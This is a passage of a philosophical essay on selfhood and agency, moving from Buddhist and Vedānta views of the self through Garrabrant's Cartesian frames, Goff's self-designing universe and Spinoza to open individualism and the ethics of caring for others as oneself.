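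Vasubandhu's Buddhist account replaces the self with a causal series of events. He held that a perception, such as seeing a fruit, leaves an effect that later events in the same series pass on until something, such as seeing a similar fruit, turns it into a memory. One person doesn't remember what another saw because no such chain connects their minds. Vasubandhu answered the question of whose memory it is by saying that an owner is only a certain kind of cause. We say that a cow belongs to someone because that person determines where it goes, and in much the same sense, a memory belongs to the earlier events that produced it.

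Later Nyāya philosophers raised the case of a teacher and pupil. The teacher's thoughts cause thoughts in the pupil, but the pupil doesn't remember the teacher's childhood. So causation alone isn't enough to explain memory, and a Buddhist who says that it must run within one person's mind has assumed what needed explaining. Buddhists reply that memory depends on a more specific causal link. Each event in a mental stream is the main material from which the next arises, as a seed is for a sprout, while the teacher contributes to the pupil's thoughts more as a farmer does to the sprout. Modern Buddhists could point to traces in a particular brain. That seems adequate, since one can describe how an experience leads to a memory without mentioning who has either.

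Whether the reply brings back a self-model depends on which part of the objection it answers. Desire for the mango does not require a self-model. If tasting has strengthened a link between the look of the fruit and reaching for it, the sight will produce the desire, even in an animal that has no thought of having eaten mangoes before. Räz's program learned to guard its line in this way. Recognition does involve a self-model, because the thought "I am touching what I saw" represents one subject at two times. The Buddhist can explain how this thought arises without a lasting self, and the thought helps people keep promises and learn from their mistakes. Siderits regards this self-model as a useful fiction, while Garfield regards it as part of being a person.

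Buddhists disagree about whether anyone can eventually act without a sense of self. Karin Meyers, whom Chadha and Nichols quote, argues that someone training herself has to regard her good desires as her own, and perhaps can stop only when the training is complete. Chadha and Nichols think this reintroduces the self, and suggest that she instead change how she represents a temptation. Buddhaghosa advised an angry person to ask whether he is angry with his enemy's hair or nails, after which the anger "finds no foothold". These instructions don't refer to a self, though the person still has to notice that the anger is his before he uses them. When a minister asked about his self-mastery, the Buddha replied that he thinks what he wants to think. He apparently saw no harm in the word "I" when the speaker doesn't take it to name an inner owner.

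### Śaṅkara on the self that does not act

Nyāya and Śaṅkara both hold, against the Buddhists, that there is a self, but according to *Brahma Sutras (Shankara Bhashya)* they disagree about whether agency is part of its nature. Śaṅkara identifies the self with Brahman, the one reality. This self only seems to be many individuals because of what he calls limiting adjuncts, such as bodies, senses and minds. Advaitins usually illustrate this with the space inside a jar, which seems separate from the space outside until the jar breaks.

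Śaṅkara's main discussion, in his commentary in *The Vedanta Sutras of Badarayana*, starts from the assumption that activity is painful and that liberation frees the self from it. If the self were an agent by nature, as fire is hot by nature, it could never stop being one, and liberation would be impossible. An opponent replies that fire keeps the power to burn even when it has no fuel, so the self might keep the power to act and avoid occasions for using it. Śaṅkara answers that a self with this power can't be sure of avoiding every occasion. This argument will persuade only those who already believe in liberation from all activity. Someone who thinks the best life is an active one could accept the first step and conclude instead that the self is an agent by nature.

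The argument from oneness doesn't depend on liberation in this way. An action involves someone who acts, something she acts with and usually something she acts on. Śaṅkara quotes an Upanishad he is interpreting: "where the Self only is all this, how should he see another?" If the self is everything, there is no second thing for it to see, use or change. A person can scratch her own arm, but only because she has parts, and Śaṅkara holds that the self has none. Elsewhere in the commentary, he argues that an action changes whatever performs it, whereas the self never changes. So for him, "the self is all there is" means that stars and people only appear to be many, not that the self is a collection of them.

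Advaita uses the example of a carpenter to explain how people still cook and chop wood. A carpenter suffers while he works with his axe and is at ease when he puts his tools away and goes home. Likewise, the self suffers while it seems to act through the mind and body in waking life and in dreams, and is at ease in deep sleep and in liberation. Śaṅkara adds that the self acts only through its instruments, just as a carpenter cuts wood only with his tools and not with his body alone.

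Śaṅkara himself points out where the comparison between the self and a carpenter fails. A carpenter has hands to pick up an axe, but the self has nothing with which to take up a mind. He therefore attributes the connection between self and mind to ignorance, because people mistake what the mind does for something the self does. Critics have asked whose ignorance this could be. The one self is pure awareness, and individuals are supposed to result from the ignorance, so neither seems able to have it.

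Rāmānuja, a later Vedānta philosopher, interpreted the same carpenter differently. In his commentary on the *Vedanta Sutras*, he argues that the self works or rests as it pleases, like a carpenter with his tools at hand. If the mind were the agent, he says, it would act all the time, because a thing without intelligence can't respond to reasons for acting now and resting later. The last step is doubtful, since a thermostat has no intelligence but still acts at some times and rests at others. Siderits uses the question of timing to argue for the opposite conclusion. He reasons that an enduring agent was there all along, so only a new event can explain why she acted when she did.

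Śaṅkara's account of how action works is surprisingly close to the Buddhists'. He assigns desires and decisions to the mind, and treats even a person's consciousness of being an agent as another thing the true self is aware of. Vasubandhu's question about what the self does here doesn't threaten his view, because he accepts that the self does nothing. For him, the self is what is aware, and its awareness isn't an activity because it is permanent.

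Someone who has understood all this may live for years afterwards, eating and teaching. Commenting on a later part of the same text, Śaṅkara explains that past deeds which have already begun to bear fruit must run their course, as a potter's wheel keeps turning after the potter stops pushing it. He also compares the liberated person to someone with an eye disorder who knows there is one moon but still sees two. On that comparison, it might still seem to the liberated person that he acts, although he no longer believes it. The *Bhagavad Gītā*, on which Śaṅkara also wrote a commentary, describes such a person as thinking "I do nothing at all" while he walks, talks and breathes. His mind still has to guide his legs, so the change is in what he takes himself to be.

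## Taking the whole universe as oneself

Śaṅkara's one self is everything there is and never acts, yet a person who has understood this still eats and teaches. "I am the universe" can be a claim about all of reality or about one person's attitude, and it has at least three readings:

- The universe as a whole is an agent.
- A finite agent, such as a person, believes that she is the universe.
- A finite agent cares about everything as she would about herself.

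None of these implies another. The universe could be an agent even if nobody believed it. A person could believe she was the universe and be wrong. Someone could care about strangers exactly as she cares about herself while knowing that they are separate from her.

### An agent with nothing outside it

The universe does not seem to meet the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for minimal agency: individuality, asymmetry and norms. Individuality requires an activity that draws a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The universe has no surroundings, and being the only thing there is does not satisfy the condition. Asymmetry also requires something outside to interact with. As for norms, a cell breaks up if it stops working, but the universe would still exist, dark and cold, if every star went out. Nor could it maintain itself as a cell does, by taking in energy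 and giving off heat, because there is nothing outside it to supply the energy or absorb the heat.

The universe has no external states, so it can't have a Markov blanket either. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, use a blanket to define what distinguishes a thing from everything else, so by their definition the universe isn't a thing. They also hold that if systems with blankets have mental properties, they have them partly because of the blanket. Extending this claim to every possible mind would imply that the universe has no mind.

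However, these definitions are meant to distinguish one thing from others, so we should expect the universe not to meet them. A fairer test would use a description of agency that still makes sense when no environment is left.

### Choosing a world

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has developed such a description. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines a Cartesian frame as a set of options for an agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each combination:

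option a combined with state e gives world a · e

The framework in *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) assumes that the agent can freely choose among its options. We therefore can't use it to determine whether something is an agent, but we can use it to work out what an agent with certain options could bring about.

In Garrabrant's example, a person decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. There are four possible worlds:

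| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in rain | Umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in rain | No umbrella in sun |

A property, such as "she has an umbrella", corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. The agent can *ensure* a property if some row lies entirely inside this set, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside. If she can do both, she *controls* it. She can *observe* a property if, for any two of her options, she also has an option that matches the first when the property is true and the second when it is false.

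The person in the table controls whether she has an umbrella. She can't observe the rain, because she doesn't have the option "umbrella only if it rains". If she looks out of the window first, she gains that option and the option "umbrella only if it is sunny". She can then observe the rain, though she still doesn't control it.

Now suppose that the agent is the whole universe and that its choice settles everything. The environment has only one state, so the table has one column and four rows, one for each world. Four worlds make 16 possible sets. One set is empty and another contains every world, which leaves 14 properties that could be either true or false:

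| Agent | Properties it controls | Properties it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Person who doesn't know the weather | 2 | 0 |
| Person who has looked out of the window | 4 | 2 |
| Universe that chooses among all four worlds | 14 | 0 |
| Bystander with one option and four possible environments | 0 | 14 |
| Universe with only one possible course | 0 | 14 |

The universe that chooses among all four worlds can ensure any property that is true in at least one of them, but it can't observe any of the 14 properties that are true in some worlds and false in others. To observe whether it rains, it would need an option that produces sun if it rains and rain if it is sunny. But the option itself settles the weather, so it would rain only if it didn't rain. Garrabrant proves more generally that no agent can both control and observe the same property, provided the environment has at least one state.

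The bystander scores 14 because she has only one option. She satisfies the rule "do this if it rains and that if it doesn't" whatever happens, since "this" and "that" are the same. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that these results seem counterintuitive and explains that observing, in this framework, means being able to make one's choice depend on something. So an all-powerful universe might know that it is raining, because it chose the rain, but it couldn't wait to see the weather before choosing.

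An agent that takes the whole universe as itself acts by selecting one whole history of the world from several, without acting on anything. This is more like a novelist deciding a plot than a person opening an umbrella, except that the novelist is not a character in the plot, whereas the universe would be choosing its own history.

"Environment" also has an unusual meaning in a Cartesian frame. It covers whatever the agent's choice leaves open, even inside the agent. If chance settled the weather and the universe chose only who carried umbrellas, the universe would have the same two-column table as the person, although nothing lay outside it. So an agent with nothing outside it could still have an environment in this formal sense.

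None of this is evidence that the universe is an agent, because anyone can write down a one-column table for any set of worlds. According to *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, every frame is a subagent of the one-column frame, which roughly means that we can describe every agent as part of, or a more limited version of, an agent that chooses everything. This follows from the definitions, whether or not anything actually does the choosing.

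### Goff's universe that acts for reasons

The philosopher Philip Goff has argued that something does. *Did the universe design itself?* (Goff, 2018) starts from the apparent fine-tuning of physics for life. For example, the strength of the force that holds atomic nuclei together is 0.007. At 0.006 or less, the universe would have contained only hydrogen, and at 0.008 or more, the hydrogen would have fused into heavier elements. Either way, there would have been no chemistry complex enough for life. The physicist Lee Smolin put the chance of all such numbers allowing life at 1 in 10^229, though how to calculate such a chance is debatable.

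The usual explanations are that God chose the numbers, or that there are so many universes that some were bound to have the right ones. Goff proposes that the universe chose them itself:

1. The universe as a whole is conscious, and it is more fundamental than its parts. Facts about people and particles hold because of facts about the whole.
2. It acts only by recognizing and responding to reasons.
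3. It forms representations of the complete future consequences of every choice open to it.
4. During its first 10^−43 seconds, the laws of physics left certain numbers open, and the universe chose values that allow intelligent life because such life is valuable.

Mapping Ignorance's *Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (2024) treats the idea as preposterous. It quotes a later version in which the agent is the universe's wave function, the mathematical description of its quantum state.

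Goff's universe is almost the opposite of a bacterium, because it has no boundary to maintain but represents all its possible futures. Goff adds that conservation of energy prevents the universe from creating or destroying matter, so it can act only by altering itself. Its norm is objective value rather than survival. If life is valuable in every possible world, the universe can follow this norm without observing anything in Garrabrant's sense, because its choice doesn't need to depend on whether life is valuable.

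The philosopher Elliott Sober objects to design arguments in general because we recognize design by knowing what human designers tend to do, and we have no such knowledge of cosmic designers. Goff replies that his universe has no arbitrary desires. It recognizes what there is reason to do, so we can expect it to promote what is valuable. He also argues that a flawless ability to recognize reasons is a simpler hypothesis than one with some particular flaw. But Goff accepts that the same preference for simplicity would favour unlimited power, which he rejects because of the suffering in the world.

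On Goff's view, the laws of physics describe the limits of what the universe can do. *Cosmopsychism and the Problem of Evil* (Cawdron, 2023) discusses his claim that this gives him an advantage over traditional theism, which has to explain why an all-powerful God allows suffering. However, the limits may be too easy to adjust. The early universe was highly ordered, and if the universe chose that order by arranging its matter exactly as it liked, it could presumably have arranged a much better world. Goff suggests that it could choose the amount of order but not the arrangement, which might then have come about at random. This is consistent, but if he can add a limit to explain every awkward fact, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

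*Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* objects that Goff explains one coincidence with another. Something that can fine-tune itself must already have just the right features for doing so, and his theory doesn't explain those.

It is also unclear how much the universe could still choose. Goff says its choices determine everything that happens, within the limits set by the laws. If the laws allow only one future, the universe has one option and, by Garrabrant's definition, controls nothing. If the laws leave some events to chance, a universe that chose the best available outcome should sometimes make good outcomes more frequent than physicists predict. Goff could say its choices match the predicted frequencies, but then they would look just like chance. His view is easiest to defend for the first 10^−43 seconds, but that is also the period when observation can test it least.

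### Spinoza's universe without ends

Spinoza identified God with nature as a whole and agreed that nothing is outside it. But his *Ethics* (1677) denies that nature has any goal. One of his arguments is that everything follows from God's nature by necessity. Another is that anyone who acts for an end wants something he lacks, and a perfect God lacks nothing.

Necessity doesn't seem enough to rule out ends in God. *Spinoza on final causes* (2009), a blog post, credits the philosopher Michael Della Rocca with the point that God might pursue an end and do so necessarily. Lin (2006), in *Teleology and Human Action in Spinoza*, agrees that there is no obvious connection between lacking freedom and lacking ends. He thinks Spinoza is really attacking the idea that God surveyed possible creations in his mind and selected one. For Spinoza, a thing and God's idea of it are the same thing, conceived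 in two ways. So the idea can't exist beforehand as a plan, because nothing can be a template for itself.

If this is right, it also counts against Goff's universe, which represents its options before it chooses. Goff can reply that most of the futures his universe represents never happen, so those representations have nothing to be identical with. He can therefore reject Spinoza's account of ideas, but he then has to explain how the universe represents things that don't exist.

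The argument about lacking something also has a gap. A healthy woman who exercises to stay healthy acts for the sake of something she already has. Spinoza could say that she doesn't yet have next year's health. That reply might work if God is eternal and has no future to secure, but it wouldn't apply to Goff's universe, which changes over time.

Goff thinks fine-tuning needs explaining because life is objectively valuable, and he grants that it would need no explanation otherwise. Spinoza's best objection is that people call things good because they are useful or pleasant to people. If Spinoza is right about value, Goff's argument fails by Goff's own standard. Spinoza also criticizes people who argue that a stone fell from a roof in order to kill a man, and who ask for the cause of every cause they are given until one takes refuge in the will of God. Goff can answer that he isn't asking for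 a purpose behind every coincidence. Any arrangement of pebbles on a beach is improbable, but only some arrangements, such as a long English word, make us look for someone who put them there, and Goff thinks fine-tuning is like the word.

Spinoza still says that God acts, meaning that everything follows from God's nature and nothing outside God compels him. This is action in the very loose sense of causing things. If everything is necessary, the universe's table has one row and one column, and the universe controls nothing. In Lin's reading, however, humans do act for ends. Nature would then contain purposes without having one itself, as a city may have no plan although many people in it do.

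### One part acting on another

The standard for agency would be far too low if the universe acted whenever one part of it affected another, as a person acts when she scratches her own arm. A dog biting a postman would then count as the universe acting on itself.

Scratching counts as something the *person* does because an itch in her arm guides her hand, and relieving it serves the whole organism. When a virus in her blood destroys a cell, one thing inside her skin also affects another, but she isn't doing anything. The dog's bite is more like the virus destroying the cell, because it may serve the dog, but nothing coordinates the dog and the postman for the sake of the universe.

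Cartesian frames give a similar result. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an operation called externalizing, which moves some of an agent's choices into its environment. If we start with the universe that chooses among all four worlds and externalize the weather, we get the person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Dividing the universe this way gives us an agent inside it, whose environment is other parts of the universe. The opposite step, combining agents into one, is always mathematically possible. We can describe four strangers at a bus stop as a single agent whose options are all the combinations of their individual options, but this doesn't mean that anyone is choosing among those combinations.

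A different kind of universe might act on itself. Suppose all of reality were a single living thing, in which one part monitored the rest and regulated it to keep the whole going. It would seem prejudiced to deny that this universe was doing something merely because nothing existed beyond it. But the part that regulates would still be distinct from what it regulates. Agency may therefore be possible without anything outside the agent, though probably not without some difference between what acts and what it acts on.

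Our universe shows no sign of such a regulating part. Signals can't travel faster than light, and if the expansion of space continues to accelerate, very distant regions will never exchange signals. Goff could say that a universe more fundamental than its parts needs no signals to coordinate them. Its agency would then depend entirely on his claim about what is fundamental, and the effects its parts have on one another would be irrelevant.

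### Calling everything "me"

A person who believes that she is the universe still has a skin, a metabolism and an environment, so she is certainly an agent. It is less clear what difference her belief makes to her actions.

Suppose a planner is deciding whether to take an umbrella. It will rain with probability 0.4, whatever the planner does.

| | Value if it rains | Value if it is sunny | Average |
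|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 6 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

It takes the umbrella. Now relabel every variable in its model as part of the planner, so that "it is raining" becomes "the weather part of me is raining". The probabilities and values stay the same, and so does the decision, because the calculation doesn't use the labels:

value of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the option × value of the outcome)

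The calculation does depend on which variables change with the decision. The umbrella comes along if the planner decides to take it, but the rain doesn't stop if the planner decides against rain. Calling both of them "me" leaves this difference in place. If the planner also comes to believe that it decides the weather, the result is different:

| What the planner believes | Choice | Average it expects | Average it gets |
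|---|---|---|---|
| The weather is not part of me, and I don't decide it | Umbrella | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| The weather is part of me, and I don't decide it | Umbrella | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| The weather is part of me, and I decide it | No umbrella, and sun | 10 | 6 |

Similarly, someone who believes that the traffic is part of her can still wait at the kerb, but she may step into the road if she believes she can stop it by deciding to. Most people already accept that they can't control some parts of themselves at will, such as their digestion. A person who takes herself to be the universe only needs to think of the weather in the same way.

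### Preserving a self that includes everything

The labels do matter if the planner's goal uses them. Suppose its goal is "preserve myself" and it has to eat ten apples to survive the winter. The apples would keep if it didn't eat them, and each apple counts as one part of the world, as does the planner's body.

| What the goal means | Eat the apples | Eat nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep my body alive | Body survives | Body dies | Eat |
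| Everything is me, and I should lose as few parts as possible | Ten parts lost | One part lost | Starve |
| Everything is me, and I should keep the same total amount of matter | Nothing lost | Nothing lost | No preference |
| Everything is me, and I should keep the most valuable parts | Apples lost | Body lost | Depends on how it values the parts |

A planner that aims to preserve "myself" can use that goal to choose between actions if the word means its body, because some actions preserve the body and others don't. If the word means the whole universe, every action changes the self, and so does staying still, because the planner's body uses up its reserves. If the planner instead aims to preserve the total amount of matter, every action succeeds, so the goal no longer favours any option.

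The last version is the most sensible, but the planner can use it only if it has a way to rank the parts that doesn't depend on the word "me". This explains why people who sincerely say they are everything don't usually starve. They still feel hunger, which depends on the state of one body and makes eating urgent. They may also mean that the apple doesn't perish when it becomes part of someone, in which case eating it harms nothing they want to preserve.

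### Two gods who are both everything

The belief "I am everything" does not solve the problem facing David Lewis's two gods, who know every impersonal fact but not which of them they are. If each believes that he is the whole universe, each can answer that he is both gods, but a decision by either one still moves only his own arm.

Suppose both gods want what is best for the people below. Stopping the thunderbolts would do 10 units of good, and stopping the manna would do 12 units of harm. Each god can lower his arm or keep throwing. Since they have the same beliefs and wishes, suppose they make the same decision.

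- If both lower their arms, the result is 10 − 12 = −2.
- If both keep throwing, the result is 0.
- If only the thunderbolt-thrower lowers his arm, the result is 10.

Both gods know that the last outcome is the best, and each thinks of both arms as his own. But each still needs to know which arm will move if he decides to lower one. This question replaces "which god am I?", and no list of impersonal facts seems to answer it.

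A god could answer it by experiment. He picks a finger at random, moves it, and sees which finger moves on which mountain. If the other god does the same and picks a different finger, each can tell which hand responds to his decision. With five fingers to choose from, they will pick the same one a fifth of the time and have to try again. To use the result, a god needs a record of his own decision about which finger to move, even though he counts everything as himself.

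He doesn't strictly need to find out which part he controls, though. In Cappelen and Dever's inventory model, the right connections can replace that knowledge, as they do for an ordinary agent.

### Is there only one subject?

A few philosophers think it is correct to regard everyone as oneself. Arnold Zuboff, in *One Self* (1990), and Daniel Kolak, in *I Am You* (2004), argue that there is only one subject of experience, who is you, me and every other conscious being. Kolak calls this view open individualism. They don't mean that we all have the same body or can read one another's minds. The view covers only conscious beings, so it doesn't extend to objects such as stones.

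Zuboff's main argument is about probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because a particular sperm met a particular egg, and because the same kind of accident happened in every earlier generation, which was very unlikely. If there is only one subject, any conscious being would have been you, so you would have existed whichever sperm had succeeded. Your existence is then not surprising, which Zuboff takes as strong evidence that there is only one subject.

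He compares it to waking up in a very large hotel. Suppose that a million guests are asleep and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes one guest at random, and if it lands tails, she wakes everyone. You wake up, knowing the rules but not the result:

probability of tails = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.999999

You should be almost certain that everyone is awake. Zuboff thinks you should reason in the same way about being alive.

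In discussing fine-tuning, Goff says that his own unlikely ancestry needs no explanation, because nothing is objectively special about his existence. That doesn't answer Zuboff, since nothing is objectively special about the guest who wakes either, and she should still infer tails. A better reply is that the guest was already in the hotel and might have stayed asleep, whereas on the ordinary view you didn't exist before you were conceived, so you weren't lucky to be selected. Zuboff can say that you still understand the possibility that you never existed, and that your existence is evidence against any theory that made it extremely unlikely. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence can be evidence in this way, and Zuboff's argument fails if it can't.

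The main objection to the view itself is that experiences seem to come in separate streams. If you have a headache and I don't, it is hard to see how one subject could be both in pain and free of it. Defenders reply that my lack of access to your headache doesn't prove that we are two subjects. If a drug makes you forget a painful operation, the pain was still yours. But you felt that pain together with your other sensations, and you still have the same body and brain. Nobody ever feels your headache together with what I now see. Defenders can insist that one subject has both experiences separately, but then "subject" no longer means what most people want it to mean, which is whatever has a group of experiences *together*.

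### What one cares about and what one can do

Even if Zuboff and Kolak are right, each person's decisions still move that person's own hands. If your headache is mine too, I still have to put the pill in your mouth to treat it.

Suppose a woman has one pill, a headache that would cause her 4 points of suffering, and a neighbour whose headache would cause him 7. She takes the pill if she cares only about herself, but gives it to him if she cares about him as much as herself. Her options and their effects are the same in both cases, and only the values she attaches to the outcomes differ. Cartesian frames likewise separate an agent's options and their effects from its values. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a theory of what an agent *could* do, to which one can later add how much the agent values each result.

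An agent can therefore care about much more than it controls. It can also control something without caring about everyone affected, like a careless driver who never thinks about the people her car may injure.

Caring about others as oneself doesn't require believing that they are oneself. Śāntideva recommended much the same concern, but he argued that there are no selves, so suffering has no owner and there is no reason to prevent only one's own. Parents also often care about a child at least as much as about themselves while knowing that the child is a separate person.

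There is another reason to keep the two ideas apart. A person may sensibly have a tooth pulled today to avoid a worse pain next month. If everyone is one subject, it seems equally sensible to hurt one person to spare another a greater pain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society's choices like those of a single person and so ignores the distinction between persons. A believer in one subject could reply that no such distinction exists. But the person who gets hurt still has her own wishes, makes her own decisions and can refuse. Someone who cares about her as he cares about himself has to decide whether that means giving her what he would choose in her place or letting her choose.
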